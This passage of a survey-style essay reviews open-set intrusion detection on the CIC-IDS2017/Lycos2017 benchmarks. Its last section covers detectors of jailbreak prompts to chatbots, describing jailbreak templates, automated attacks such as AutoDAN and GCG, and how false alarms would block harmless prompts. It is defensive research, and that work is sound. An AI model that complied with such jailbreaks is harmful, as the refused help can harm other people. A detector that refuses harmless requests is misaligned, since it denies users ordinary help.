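*RPM-Net* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) learns a reciprocal point for each known class, which represents everything outside that class. Training moves members of the class away from this point, so known classes move to the edge of the embedding space and unknown flows should land in the middle. The detector assigns a flow to the class whose reciprocal point is farthest away, and rejects the flow if even that distance is small.

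On CIC-IDS2017, the best version of RPM-Net had an AUROC of 0.9735 for unknown classes, almost the same as CLOSR's 0.974, but the tests differ too much to rank the two methods. RPM-Net was trained on benign traffic and four common attacks and tested on four unknown classes, while CLOSR was trained on 11 attacks and tested on two unknown classes.

The RPM-Net results also show that two methods with the same AUROC can differ widely on another measure. The basic version of RPM-Net and an older method, the extreme value machine, both had an AUROC of 0.960. But on the area under the precision–recall curve for unknown flows, which depends heavily on the share of rejections that are correct, RPM-Net scored 0.652 and the extreme value machine 0.297. Wilkie and colleagues do not report this measure for unseen attacks.

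*Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence for Robust Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) describes a second model that learns to predict when a classifier is wrong. In its open-set test, denial-of-service attacks were unknown and made up half the data. The known half came from a set in which about one flow in six was misclassified, so the results aren't comparable with CLOSR's. Zaro tried a simpler rule, rejecting flows whose highest class probability was low, but it did not make up for the classifiers' poor detection of unseen attack families.

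Research on encrypted traffic raises a doubt about separating known classes as strongly as CLOSR does. In *The Split Protocol Decides the Result*, Sharma, Saini and Behl (2026) trained a network to recognise applications and rejected flows far from the average embedding of every known application. With thresholds that accepted 95% of known flows, this rule accepted 36% of flows from unknown applications, compared with 56% for a rule based on softmax probabilities.

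But the contrastive training did not produce this advantage. When Sharma and colleagues removed all the loss terms that shape distances between embeddings, the AUROC rose from 0.919 to 0.949. Across five versions of the network, better separation between known classes went with worse rejection (correlation −0.88). They attribute this to well-separated classes covering more of the sphere, which makes an unknown flow more likely to land near one of them.

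Five versions are too few to establish a general rule, and CLOSR may avoid the problem because each class has its own sphere. Wilkie and colleagues did not compare separate spheres with a shared one, so it is unclear how much of CLOSR's advantage comes from separating them.

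## Lycos2017: what the network experiments can and cannot show

The main results for CLAN, CLAD and CLOSR all come from Lycos2017, a corrected version of the CIC-IDS2017 benchmark. Wilkie and colleagues count 1,789,954 flows in 14 classes, with more than a million benign flows and only 11 flows in the smallest attack class. This is plenty of data for testing detectors on known attacks in familiar traffic, but far too little for testing them on new attacks. Their split of the data also leaves new benign behaviour almost untested.

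### A week of simulated traffic

The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity recorded CIC-IDS2017 over five days in July 2017. Software agents modelled on real users' activity generated the benign traffic, and four machines on a separate network attacked ten machines. A program called CICFlowMeter turned the packets into 2,830,743 flows with about 80 features each.

Rosay, Cheval and colleagues, in *Network Intrusion Detection* (2022), found serious mistakes in that program when they tried to reproduce its output. Thirty-four features were wrong, and 23 were still wrong in a later version, partly because it counted the first packet of every flow twice when computing packet lengths. It also misread some packets' protocols and recorded four features twice under different names.

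The worst error was in how CICFlowMeter handled the end of a connection. Under TCP, the protocol that carries most web traffic, a connection closes normally only after both sides have sent a closing packet. CICFlowMeter ended the flow at the first closing packet and put the remaining packets into new flows. *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset* (Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen, 2021) found that these extra flows made up 25.9% of the dataset. They look much the same after benign connections and attacks, and their labels were inconsistent.

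Rosay and colleagues wrote a program, LycoSTand, which discards the leftovers and recalculates the features from the original packets. They also relabelled the flows. The table compares the original dataset with Lycos2017. The last column is for Engelen and colleagues' corrected version, which sets aside attack flows in which the attacker sent no data, except for port scans, which need no data.

| Class | CIC-IDS2017 | Lycos2017 | Engelen and colleagues |
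|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 2,273,097 | 1,395,659 | 1,823,964 |
| Port scan | 158,930 | 160,106 | 159,023 |
| Hulk flood | 231,073 | 158,988 | 158,469 |
| Distributed flood (DDoS) | 128,027 | 95,683 | 95,123 |
| GoldenEye flood | 10,293 | 6,765 | 7,567 |
| Slowloris | 5,796 | 5,674 | 4,001 |
| Slow HTTP Test | 5,499 | 4,866 | 1,742 |
| FTP password guessing | 7,938 | 4,003 | 3,973 |
| SSH password guessing | 5,897 | 2,959 | 2,980 |
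| Web password guessing | 1,507 | 1,360 | 151 |
| Botnet | 1,966 | 735 | 738 |
| Cross-site scripting | 652 | 661 | 27 |
| SQL injection | 21 | 12 | 12 |
| Heartbleed | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Infiltration | 36 | 0 | 32 |

The Lycos2017 column adds up to about 48,000 more flows than Wilkie and colleagues report. They may have used a different release or removed some flows.

The corrections made the data much easier to classify. In Rosay and colleagues' tests, a simple linear method flagged 22.1% of benign flows with the original features and 6.4% with the corrected ones. On Lycos2017, a single decision tree caught 99.92% of attacks and flagged 0.08% of benign flows. Detecting known attacks in this dataset is therefore a nearly solved problem, and small differences between detectors on these attacks mean little.

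### Errors that remain

Lycos2017 has no infiltration attacks because Rosay and colleagues dropped all of Thursday afternoon's traffic. Many flows from those hours had benign labels but looked like a port scan, probably run by the intruder after breaking in. Liuliakov and colleagues' detector raised unusually many alarms on Thursday that were counted as false, and some of them may therefore have been correct.

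New features can't correct for an attack that was badly executed. The Hulk tool is supposed to keep a web server's connections open, but Engelen and colleagues found that it sent the server requests to close them, which made the attack ineffective. Hulk accounts for 36% of the attack flows in Lycos2017.

Many of the other attack flows may be empty, meaning that they carry no data from the attacker. Engelen and colleagues' filter left only 27 cross-site scripting flows and 151 for web password guessing, while Lycos2017 has 661 and 1,360. The difference suggests that most Lycos2017 flows in these two classes, and about two thirds of those for Slow HTTP Test, are empty. An empty connection can still result from an attack, such as when a flood has brought the server down. But a detector that examines one flow at a time has little basis for telling such a connection from an ordinary failed one,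 unless the attack tool leaves some other trace.

These are also the only three classes on which CLAN beat all the other self-supervised detectors, so its lead in mean AUROC may depend partly on how well it recognises empty connections. Repeating the comparison on Engelen and colleagues' version would test this.

High overall accuracy can obscure such problems. When Engelen and colleagues trained a random forest on the original data, its overall accuracy was 99%, but it detected only 45% of botnet flows. It had learned to recognise failed connections instead of botnet traffic. With corrected data, it detected 99% of botnet flows, and overall accuracy was still 99%.

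Later studies found more errors. *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets* documents mistakes in how the attacks were run, labelled and described in CIC-IDS2017 and its successor, CSE-CIC-IDS2018. The 2025 survey *Network Intrusion Datasets* lists several repaired versions, so two papers that claim to use "corrected CIC-IDS2017" may not have used the same flows.

### Twenty-three unseen attack flows

CLAD's results on unseen attacks are based on 11 Heartbleed flows and 12 SQL injection flows. According to the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity's *IDS 2017* page, the SQL injection attack lasted two minutes and the Heartbleed attack lasted twenty. Each involved one attacker and one victim.

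With only 11 Heartbleed flows and 12 SQL injection flows, a recall of exactly 95% is impossible for either attack. Missing one flow lowers recall to 90.9% for Heartbleed and 91.7% for SQL injection, so reaching at least 95% means catching every flow. Unless the software interpolates, FPR@95 therefore depends entirely on the lowest-scoring attack flow.

A threshold set at the lowest of $n$ attack scores will usually miss more than 5% of later flows from the same attack. If the flows are independent, the probability that its true recall is below $p$ is

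$$p^n.$$

For $n=11$, this probability is 5% at $p=0.76$, so we can be 95% confident only that the true recall is above 76%. For $n=12$, the limit is 78%. Confirming a recall above 95% in this way would take 59 flows. Flows from one short attack are unlikely to be independent, so even these limits are optimistic.

Single flows also have a large effect on AUROC. A detector that ranks ten of the twelve SQL injection flows above all benign traffic and the other two below it scores 0.83 instead of 1. Wilkie and colleagues averaged each result over 20 training runs, which reduces the randomness from training but not from the choice of attacks, because every run used the same 23 flows. The test behind the statistical significance they report for CLAD's lead probably compared training runs, and if so, it has the same limitation.

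The false positive rate comes from well over half a million benign test flows, so its sampling error is tiny, but the random split limits what it can show.

### Random halves of the same captures

Because Wilkie and colleagues split the flows at random, a benign program that produced $k$ flows during the week is absent from the training half with probability of about

$$2^{-k}.$$

If a program produced ten flows, the chance that a random split would put all of them in the test half is 1 in 1,024. Among 1,000 such programs, about one would appear only in the test half. A random split therefore leaves hardly any new benign behaviour to cause false alarms. If the researchers had instead trained on Monday to Thursday and tested on Friday, every program that first ran on Friday would have been new to the detector.

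Splitting by day would help, but the dataset covers only five consecutive days, which Rosay and colleagues consider too few for studying gradual changes in traffic.

A random split can also put copies of the same flow in both the training and test halves. Zaro removed exact duplicates and flows with conflicting labels from a corrected release of CIC-IDS2017, which left only 7,695 port scans, compared with 159,023 in Engelen and colleagues' version. If Lycos2017 contains a similar share of duplicates, most port scans in the test half have an identical copy in the training half, and a detector trained on attacks could detect them by memorising those copies.

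Other benchmarks have this problem too. *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion* (2026) cites published figures on duplication and on overlap between training and test data for CIC-IDS2017 and two other common datasets, UNSW-NB15 and ToN-IoT. Keeping all copies of a flow on the same side of the split would prevent exact overlap, but near-copies would remain.

### Model selection with attack labels

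Every detector has settings that someone must choose before training, such as the network's size and the size of the training steps. In both studies, Wilkie and colleagues tried 200 random combinations of settings for each neural network and evaluated each combination by cross-validation. They divided the training data into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this until each part had served as the test. In the CLAD study, they kept the combination with the highest mean AUROC.

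Computing AUROC requires labelled attacks, so known attacks influenced the settings of every benign-only detector in that study, as they probably did for CLAN. A security team without labelled attacks couldn't tune the detectors this way and might get worse results.

The training loss is a poor substitute. For Deep SVDD, a collapsed network has the lowest loss. For CLAN, widening the range of random changes makes altered flows easier to recognise, which tends to lower the loss but doesn't necessarily help detect real attacks.

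On known attacks, this tuning probably makes the benign-only detectors look better than they would in practice, so it doesn't exaggerate CLAD's advantage over them. On unseen attacks, it could make them look better or worse, because settings that suit 11 known classes may not suit a twelfth. Reporting the median score over all 200 combinations, as well as the best score, would show roughly what a team could expect from settings chosen without labels.

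### Two scores for Deep SVDD

Deep SVDD's mean AUROC over all 13 attack classes is 0.887 in the CLAN study but 0.754 in the CLAD study. The table compares the seven benign-only detectors that appear in both. AutoSVM fits a one-class SVM to flows compressed by an autoencoder.

| Detector | CLAN study | CLAD study | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-class SVM | 0.821 | 0.821 | 0 |
| DUAD | 0.927 | 0.935 | +0.008 |
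| DAE-LR | 0.891 | 0.907 | +0.016 |
| Autoencoder | 0.833 | 0.855 | +0.022 |
| AutoSVM | 0.826 | 0.768 | −0.058 |
| Isolation forest | 0.839 | 0.778 | −0.060 |
| Deep SVDD | 0.887 | 0.754 | −0.134 |

The data are almost certainly the same, because the one-class SVM's AUROCs match to six decimal places on all 13 classes. Such a match would be extremely unlikely with a different split or different features.

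The training procedures in the CLAN and CLAD studies differ in at least two ways. In the CLAN study, Wilkie and colleagues gave each competing detector the network design from its original paper. In the CLAD study, they tuned the width and depth of every network and used cosine distance for all models. Cosine distance is a plausible cause of Deep SVDD's lower score, because the method normally uses Euclidean distance, which also depends on an embedding's length.

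But this may not be the whole explanation. An isolation forest uses neither a neural network nor a distance between embeddings, yet its mean AUROC also fell by 0.060. Random variation or a different search over settings could have caused that drop, and either might have affected Deep SVDD too. The CLAD study averaged 20 runs, while the CLAN study mentions no repeated runs for this comparison. Training Deep SVDD with each distance and everything else unchanged would show how much the distance matters.

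Deep SVDD ranks third among the eight conventional anomaly detectors in the CLAN study but last of seven in the CLAD study, so its rank in either table is weak evidence about the method.

Because the data match, we can also compare CLAD with detectors that appear only in the CLAN study. SimSiam, trained on benign flows alone, has a mean AUROC of 0.981 on Heartbleed and SQL injection, compared with CLAD's 0.997. Including SimSiam would have cut CLAD's lead on unseen attacks from 0.061 to 0.015, though CLAD may still have a large advantage in false positive rate.

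### From one network to another

Wilkie and colleagues say that CLAD and CLOSR still need to be tested against adversarial attacks, with noisy training data and on a second network. An adversary could pad packets or slow down a transfer to make a flow's features look more like benign ones. To test the effect of noisy data, researchers could take Thursday afternoon's suspected port scans from the original recordings, add them to the benign training flows and measure how much realistic labelling errors harm a detector.

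There is more evidence on changing networks, and most of it is discouraging. *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) describes tests of classifiers trained on CIC-IDS2017 and used to detect attacks in CSE-CIC-IDS2018, and the reverse. The change is fairly mild, because both datasets come from the same institute and share features and attack types. AdaBoost, like random forest and XGBoost, combines many simple classifiers. The false positive rates can be calculated from the reported balanced accuracy, which is the mean of recall and the share of benign flows accepted.

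| Trained on | Tested on | Classifier | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 2018 | Random forest | 68.3% | 10.9% |
| 2017 | 2018 | AdaBoost | 36.7% | 7.1% |
| 2017 | 2018 | XGBoost | 23.5% | 0.1% |
| 2018 | 2017 | Random forest | 40.1% | 8.5% |
| 2018 | 2017 | AdaBoost | 63.3% | 32.1% |

Rosay and colleagues' random forest had a recall of 99.98% and a false positive rate of 0.06% within Lycos2017. The comparison is rough because the versions of the data may differ, but errors in feature extraction alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap. XGBoost kept its false positive rate low on the new network but missed three quarters of the attacks.

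Training only on benign data doesn't solve the problem. *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks* (2026) cites work by D'Hooge and colleagues in which unsupervised detectors also performed substantially worse, on average, on a different dataset. It also cites a study of industrial device networks in which macro F1 fell by up to 30 percentage points.

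The cause of these losses is hard to identify because the benign traffic, the attacks and the recording equipment all change together, and sometimes the features do too. *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection* (2026) uses all available features when testing within each dataset, but only the seven that UNSW-NB15 and ToN-IoT share when testing across them. Any drop could come partly from losing features. Using those seven in both kinds of test would rule out that cause.

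High recall on another network can also be misleading, because a detector that flags all traffic from an unfamiliar network would catch every attack in it. *Are Existing Out-Of-Distribution Techniques Suitable for Network Intrusion Detection?* (2023) reports that simple combinations of detectors identified almost 100% of unknown malicious traffic, some of it from different networks. Such recall is informative only alongside the false positive rate on benign traffic from the same network.

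### An experiment to separate new attacks from new benign traffic

A better experiment would make some benign behaviour as unfamiliar to the detector as the unseen attacks. CIC-IDS2017 includes benign web browsing, file transfer, remote login and email. Its original packets are public, so researchers could label the benign flows by service and leave one service at a time out of training, along with one class of attack.

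They would set the threshold on familiar benign flows, then measure recall on the missing attack and the false positive rate on the missing service. They would also measure

$$P\big(s(\text{new attack}) > s(\text{new benign})\big),$$

the AUROC for separating new attacks from new benign flows. If a detector responds only to unfamiliarity, this should be close to 0.5 when the two are about equally unlike the training data. A higher value would mean that the detector had learned something about hostility.

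The table shows two invented detectors. The last row is for the million-flow network, assuming that 1% of its benign flows come from new programs.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar benign flows flagged | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Unseen attacks caught | 95% | 95% |
| New benign flows flagged | 95% | 10% |
| False alarms a day | 14,400 | 5,900 |

A random split measures little more than the first two rows, so the two detectors would look equally good on it. In use, Detector A would raise more than twice as many false alarms as the other.

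When a detector is trained on attacks, it matters which service is missing from the benign training data. Suppose the training data contain SSH password guessing but no benign SSH logins. A detector such as CLAD might then learn that all SSH traffic is hostile. Retraining it without the password-guessing flows would show whether they had raised the false positive rate on benign logins. This test would resemble the experiments by Ye and colleagues, in which labels for one kind of anomaly made detectors worse at finding others, but it would measure errors on benign traffic instead.

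A second dataset could separate the effect of new benign traffic from that of new attacks. Researchers could train a detector on one dataset, then compute four AUROCs by pairing benign flows from each dataset with attacks from each. If replacing only the benign flows causes most of the drop in AUROC, the main problem is unfamiliar benign traffic, whereas if replacing only the attacks does, the detector fails to recognise new versions of them. Both datasets would need the same feature-extraction program, so that differences between programs aren't mistaken for differences between networks.

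The experiment would also need more varied attacks. Engelen and colleagues recommend using several tools and configurations for each type of attack. Researchers could then leave out whole attack runs instead of single flows, and calculate the uncertainty from the number of runs. Counted in runs, Lycos2017 has little more than one example of each unseen attack.

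## Detecting hostile prompts to language models

Records of prompts to language models cover a much longer period than the five days of Lycos2017. Here too, a detector can be trained on benign data alone or with known attacks added.

Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, such as those for help with a crime. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make the model comply anyway. A separate detector can check each prompt, and a company can update the detector much more often than the chatbot.

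The detector's embedding can come from a text encoder, which turns a prompt into a vector that reflects its meaning. It can also come from the chatbot's activations, the vectors that each layer of the model computes for every word or word fragment. Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) explain in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* that early layers mostly represent local grammar, while deeper ones represent meaning.

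### Ten months of jailbreaks

For *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) assembled 19,650 benign prompts and about 3,900 jailbreaks dated from February to December 2023. The benign prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks came from a website where users shared and voted on templates that work with any harmful request. For each day, Piet and colleagues drew ten templates at random, favouring those with many or fast-rising votes, and added a different harmful request to each. Most of the other jailbreaks came from online forums.

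They then trained a small language model to classify prompts, using human-labeled benign prompts and jailbreaks from the first month. When they left this classifier unchanged, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months, so the closed-world assumption about attacks failed here too, but gradually.

Ordering the data by date also tests the classifier on benign prompts from later months, which the random split of Lycos2017 does not do. The false positive rate stayed fairly low, but all the benign prompts came from one source. Piet and colleagues also left out harmless forum prompts about role-playing and fictional worlds because they are not typical of ordinary use. Many jailbreaks involve role-playing too, so the omitted prompts would probably have been among the hardest to classify.

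The 3,000 jailbreaks from the website use only 76 templates, so the attacks are less varied than they appear. Their timing depends on a model of how votes affect use, so much of the measured drift is simulated.

### Retraining on the classifier's own labels

Piet and colleagues tried two ways of keeping the classifier up to date. In one, they retrained it every week on new prompts with human labels. In the other, the current classifier labelled each week's prompts, and they trained the next version on those labels as if they were correct.

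| Arrangement | Recall at 1% false positives | Recall at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 98.0% | 95.8% |
| Weekly, with human labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Weekly, with its own labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |

At the stricter threshold, retraining the classifier on its own labels cut the share of jailbreaks it missed from 4.2% to 0.3%, with no human labelling after the first month. Piet and colleagues attribute this to jailbreaks changing slowly. New ones resembled older ones closely enough for the classifier to label them correctly, and retraining then prepared it for the next small change.

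The method needs enough human-labelled data at the start. With only one week of it, retraining the classifier weekly on its own labels gave a recall of 97.5% at 1% false positives, and retraining monthly gave 96.7%. Retraining on human labels gave 99.8% on both schedules. Without retraining, recall was 98.0%, so the classifier's own labels did not help at this threshold.

Retraining on fewer prompts saved money but removed the benefit of retraining. After a full month of initial training, Piet and colleagues kept only the half of each week's prompts that the classifier was least certain about. Recall was 97.8%, about the same as without retraining. Uncertain prompts show where the classifier needs to improve, but the classifier's labels for them are the most likely to be wrong.

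In another test, they froze the language model and retrained only a small output layer. Recall was 95.6% with its own labels and 99.9% with human labels. The frozen embedding evidently contained enough information to recognise the new jailbreaks, but the classifier needed correct labels to use it. The experiment with CLAD's frozen network gave a similar result for unseen network attacks.

### A monitor for new kinds of attack

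Retraining on its own labels can't correct a classifier that confidently labels a new kind of jailbreak as benign. Piet and colleagues therefore built a separate monitor that tests what a prompt does instead of how it looks:

1. Check whether the chatbot's answer was harmful, and stop if it was not.
2. Use a language model to separate the harmful request from the text around it.
3. Combine that text with ten other harmful requests, each for a different kind of harm, and collect a model's answers.
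4. Raise an alarm if the answers contain at least five kinds of harm.

On the main dataset, the monitor caught 95.9% of jailbreaks that had produced a harmful answer and 81.5% of all jailbreaks, with a false positive rate of 1%. The retrained classifier had a recall of 99.8% at the same false positive rate.

The order reversed on AutoDAN and GCG, two automated attack methods absent from the dataset. The table shows the share caught among attacks that produced a harmful answer.

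| Attack method | Monitor | Retrained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 51% | 10% |
| GCG | 79% | 14% |

As in the network experiments, near-perfect recall on familiar attacks did not carry over to a very different kind of attack. The monitor did better because it doesn't rely on new attacks resembling old ones. It also doesn't classify prompts as hostile just because they are unfamiliar, since the check ends if the answer is harmless.

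However, the monitor can act only after the chatbot has produced an answer, and it needs ten more answers for each suspicious prompt. Some of its false alarms came from harmless prompts with words such as "wound" or "abuse". Using the monitor to recheck everything the classifier had accepted raised recall from 99.8% to 99.9% and the false positive rate from 1% to 1.1%.

*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) proposes finding new jailbreaks more directly, by looking for prompts unlike those the deployed detector was trained to handle. This brings back the problem that unfamiliar prompts can be harmless.

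### Detectors fitted to safe text

Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Typical*, argue that a detector should learn what safe prompts look like and flag anything else. Their first experiment shows that the choice of distance matters. Using an existing text encoder, they compared 10,000 safe texts with 2,000 toxic ones. Euclidean distance from the mean safe embedding had an AUROC of 0.733. Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account how much safe embeddings vary in each direction, had an AUROC of 0.944. With $\Sigma$ for the covariance matrix of the safe embeddings, it is

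$$d_M(z)=\sqrt{(z-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)}.$$

The full system, T3, uses three text encoders. With each, it computes four numbers describing where a prompt lies among its nearest neighbours, such as whether it falls within the neighbourhood of any safe reference prompt. A one-class SVM or a mixture of Gaussians then learns which values are normal for safe prompts. On two collections of hate speech, T3 had an FPR@95 of 2.0% and 3.5%, compared with 75.2% and 61.7% for the best competing detector.

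These results may be consistent with the network evidence, in which unfamiliar benign data caused many false alarms, because the safe test prompts came from a held-out part of T3's own corpus of instructions for chatbots, while the harmful texts came from other datasets. Both hate-speech collections contain Twitter posts, so a detector could score well by recognising posts from Twitter, but it would then flag harmless ones too.

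The same problem affects the finding that T3, trained only on English, works in more than 14 languages. If the safe prompts in that test were also English, a detector that flagged every non-English prompt would score perfectly. Testing on harmless prompts in each language would show whether T3 detects harm or only unfamiliar text.

Two of the four numbers also depend on the other prompts in the test batch, because T3 draws a ball around each prompt just large enough to contain its nearest neighbours from that batch. If the batch has many similar harmful texts, the balls around them are small and unlikely to contain any safe reference prompts. The same jailbreak could therefore get a different score if it were the only one among thousands of ordinary prompts.

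Ganguly and colleagues tested T3 on OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that look harmful, and reported 75% fewer mistaken refusals than with traditional methods. This is evidence that T3 does not simply react to alarming words, though a relative reduction doesn't show how many mistakes remain.

### Why new topics, languages and images look anomalous

A general-purpose embedding represents a prompt's topic, language and style as well as any harmful intent. A distance score combines differences in all of these, so a harmless prompt can be far from the training data for reasons unrelated to safety.

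Suppose an embedding has two coordinates which, among the safe training prompts, are independent and Gaussian with mean 0. The first varies with topic and has a standard deviation of 1. The second varies with language and has a standard deviation of 0.1, because nearly all the prompts are in English. The thresholds in the table allow 5% false positives on the training data.

| Prompt | Embedding | Euclidean distance (threshold 1.96) | Mahalanobis distance (threshold 2.45) |
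|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak in English | $(3,\,0)$ | 3 | 3 |
| Harmless question in French | $(0,\,0.8)$ | 0.8 | 8 |
| Harmless question on a new topic | $(3,\,0)$ | 3 | 3 |

Mahalanobis distance gives more weight to features that vary little across the training prompts. Those prompts hardly vary in language, so the French question gets the highest score. The same weighting improved detection of toxic text in Ganguly and colleagues' experiment. Neither distance can separate the jailbreak from the question on a new topic, because the two prompts have the same embedding.

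Adding harmless French prompts to the training data would stop the detector from flagging them as hostile. Another option is to train the encoder to ignore language. Jiang, Xu and colleagues' detector, MLJailDe, uses prompts translated into 11 languages and learns similar representations for jailbreaks with similar intent, whatever their language. Its F1 score was 98.5%, and averaged 97.1% on languages absent from its training data. Since MLJailDe trains on both benign prompts and jailbreaks, this is evidence that labelled examples of both can reduce errors on an unfamiliar kind of benign prompt as well as on attacks.

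Images add more ways for a harmless input to be unusual. Some jailbreaks hide a written request inside an image. If the benign training images are mostly photographs, such an attack will look anomalous, but so will a screenshot of a tax form.

### Hostile concepts instead of hostile examples

A compromise is to fit the detector to safe inputs but describe each input by its similarity to hostile ideas. Nian, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *JailDAM*, used this approach for chatbots that accept images. They asked a language model to turn content rules into lists of unsafe concepts, with about 40 for each category of harm. CLIP, the image-text network described earlier, embeds the concepts and the user's input. If $e$ is the input's embedding, $p_k$ that of concept $k$, and $d$ the number of dimensions, the input's features are

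$$a_k=\frac{\exp(e\cdot p_k/\sqrt d)}{\sum_j\exp(e\cdot p_j/\sqrt d)}.$$

An autoencoder learns to reconstruct these features for safe inputs, and a large reconstruction error raises an alarm. The features sum to 1, so they show which concepts an input resembles most but not how strongly it resembles them. Adding the same amount to every dot product leaves every $a_k$ unchanged. An input close to every unsafe concept can therefore have the same features as one far from all of them.

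JailDAM had AUROCs of 0.947 to 0.961 on three collections of image-based jailbreaks. Its overall AUROC was 0.955, compared with 0.851 for the best competing detector, which uses harmful examples. But during the test, JailDAM also replaces rarely used concepts with information from new inputs. Without these updates, the detector is fitted only to safe inputs, and its AUROCs fell to 0.904, 0.838 and 0.853. The size of the gain from updating is uncertain because the updated version scored 0.873 on the third collection in this comparison but 0.947 in the main results.

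Nian and colleagues used the same benign dataset, MM-Vet, with all three collections of jailbreaks, so the test covers several kinds of attack but little variety in benign inputs. They also don't report the detector's false positive rate. By the bound used earlier, an AUROC of 0.955 guarantees only that FPR@95 is at most 90%.

### Evidence from internal activations

Activations can show how a chatbot processes a prompt, which might reveal more than the wording alone. Kadali and Papalexakis found that benign prompts and jailbreaks form separate clusters in features derived from activations, and they trained a simple classifier on both groups. However, such separation may not hold on new data. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues found in controlled experiments that classifiers of this type learn superficial patterns instead of harmful meaning, much like the classifier that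 treated blue as a sign of anomaly.

*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector, MTK, that is not trained on jailbreaks. At every layer, MTK compares a prompt's activations with those of stored benign prompts and openly harmful requests, and records how highly the benign ones rank among the prompt's nearest neighbours. An ordinary prompt should stay close to benign prompts throughout, whereas a jailbreak tends to start near harmful requests and move towards benign prompts in the later layers, which determine whether the chatbot complies. The ranks form a sequence across layers, and an isolation forest fitted only to sequences from benign prompts flags unusual ones.

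On the chatbot Llama 2, MTK caught 95% of jailbreaks and flagged 5% of ordinary prompts. It flagged only 2% of harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a shopkeeper's question about common shoplifting methods. This is encouraging for one kind of unfamiliar benign prompt, but it does not cover new languages or subjects.

Across ten kinds of attack on Llama 2, MTK's mean AUROC was 0.94. If both groups of scores were Gaussian with equal spread, this AUROC would mean a recall of about 71% at 5% false positives, so the 95% figure may not be typical of all ten. The attacks were built from AdvBench, a public list of harmful requests that Zhang and colleagues suggest as a source of the stored examples. Any overlap between the attacks and the stored examples would make detection easier.

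The final models in JailDAM and MTK learn only from safe inputs, but their features depend on known kinds of harm, so describing these detectors as "trained only on benign data" leaves out an important part of their design. CLAD instead uses labelled attacks to change the encoder. Testing both approaches with the same text encoder or chatbot would show which generalises better.

Other detectors also use the chatbot's answer. Tint argues in *PROOD* that methods that flag unfamiliar prompts often struggle with prompts that are disguised or look harmless, and scores the prompt and answer together. *TrajGuard* describes a detector that tracks the chatbot's activations as it writes and runs a further check only if the estimated risk stays high. The detector stopped 95% of attacks on average across 12 attack methods, with a false positive rate below 1.5%. A network detector that examines one flow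 at a time has no comparable evidence about whether an attack succeeded.

### Jailbreaks are less rare than network attacks

While cleaning the WildChat data, Piet and colleagues found 54 jailbreaks among 19,704 prompts, or 0.27%. They examined only prompts that had produced an answer flagged as harmful, so the true share may be higher. Even 0.27% is 27 times the share of attacks in the million-flow network.

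The table applies this share to a service with 1,000,000 prompts a day. It assumes that the reported rates carry over to the service.

| Detector | Recall | False positive rate | Correct alarms a day | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier retrained on its own labels | 99.7% | 0.1% | 2,692 | 997 | 73% |
| Same classifier, looser threshold | 99.8% | 1% | 2,695 | 9,973 | 21% |
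| MTK | 95% | 5% | 2,565 | 49,865 | 5% |

At the false positive rate of 0.1%, most alarms here are correct. The same rate would be far too high for the million-flow network, where only about one alarm in 11 would be real. The rate is hard to measure precisely, because 0.1% of the 19,650 benign prompts is only about 20 false alarms.

A false alarm in network monitoring usually takes up an analyst's time, while a prompt detector may automatically block a harmless request. At MTK's threshold, a service that did this would refuse one in 20 harmless prompts, and people who write in less common languages or ask about unusual subjects could be refused much more often.
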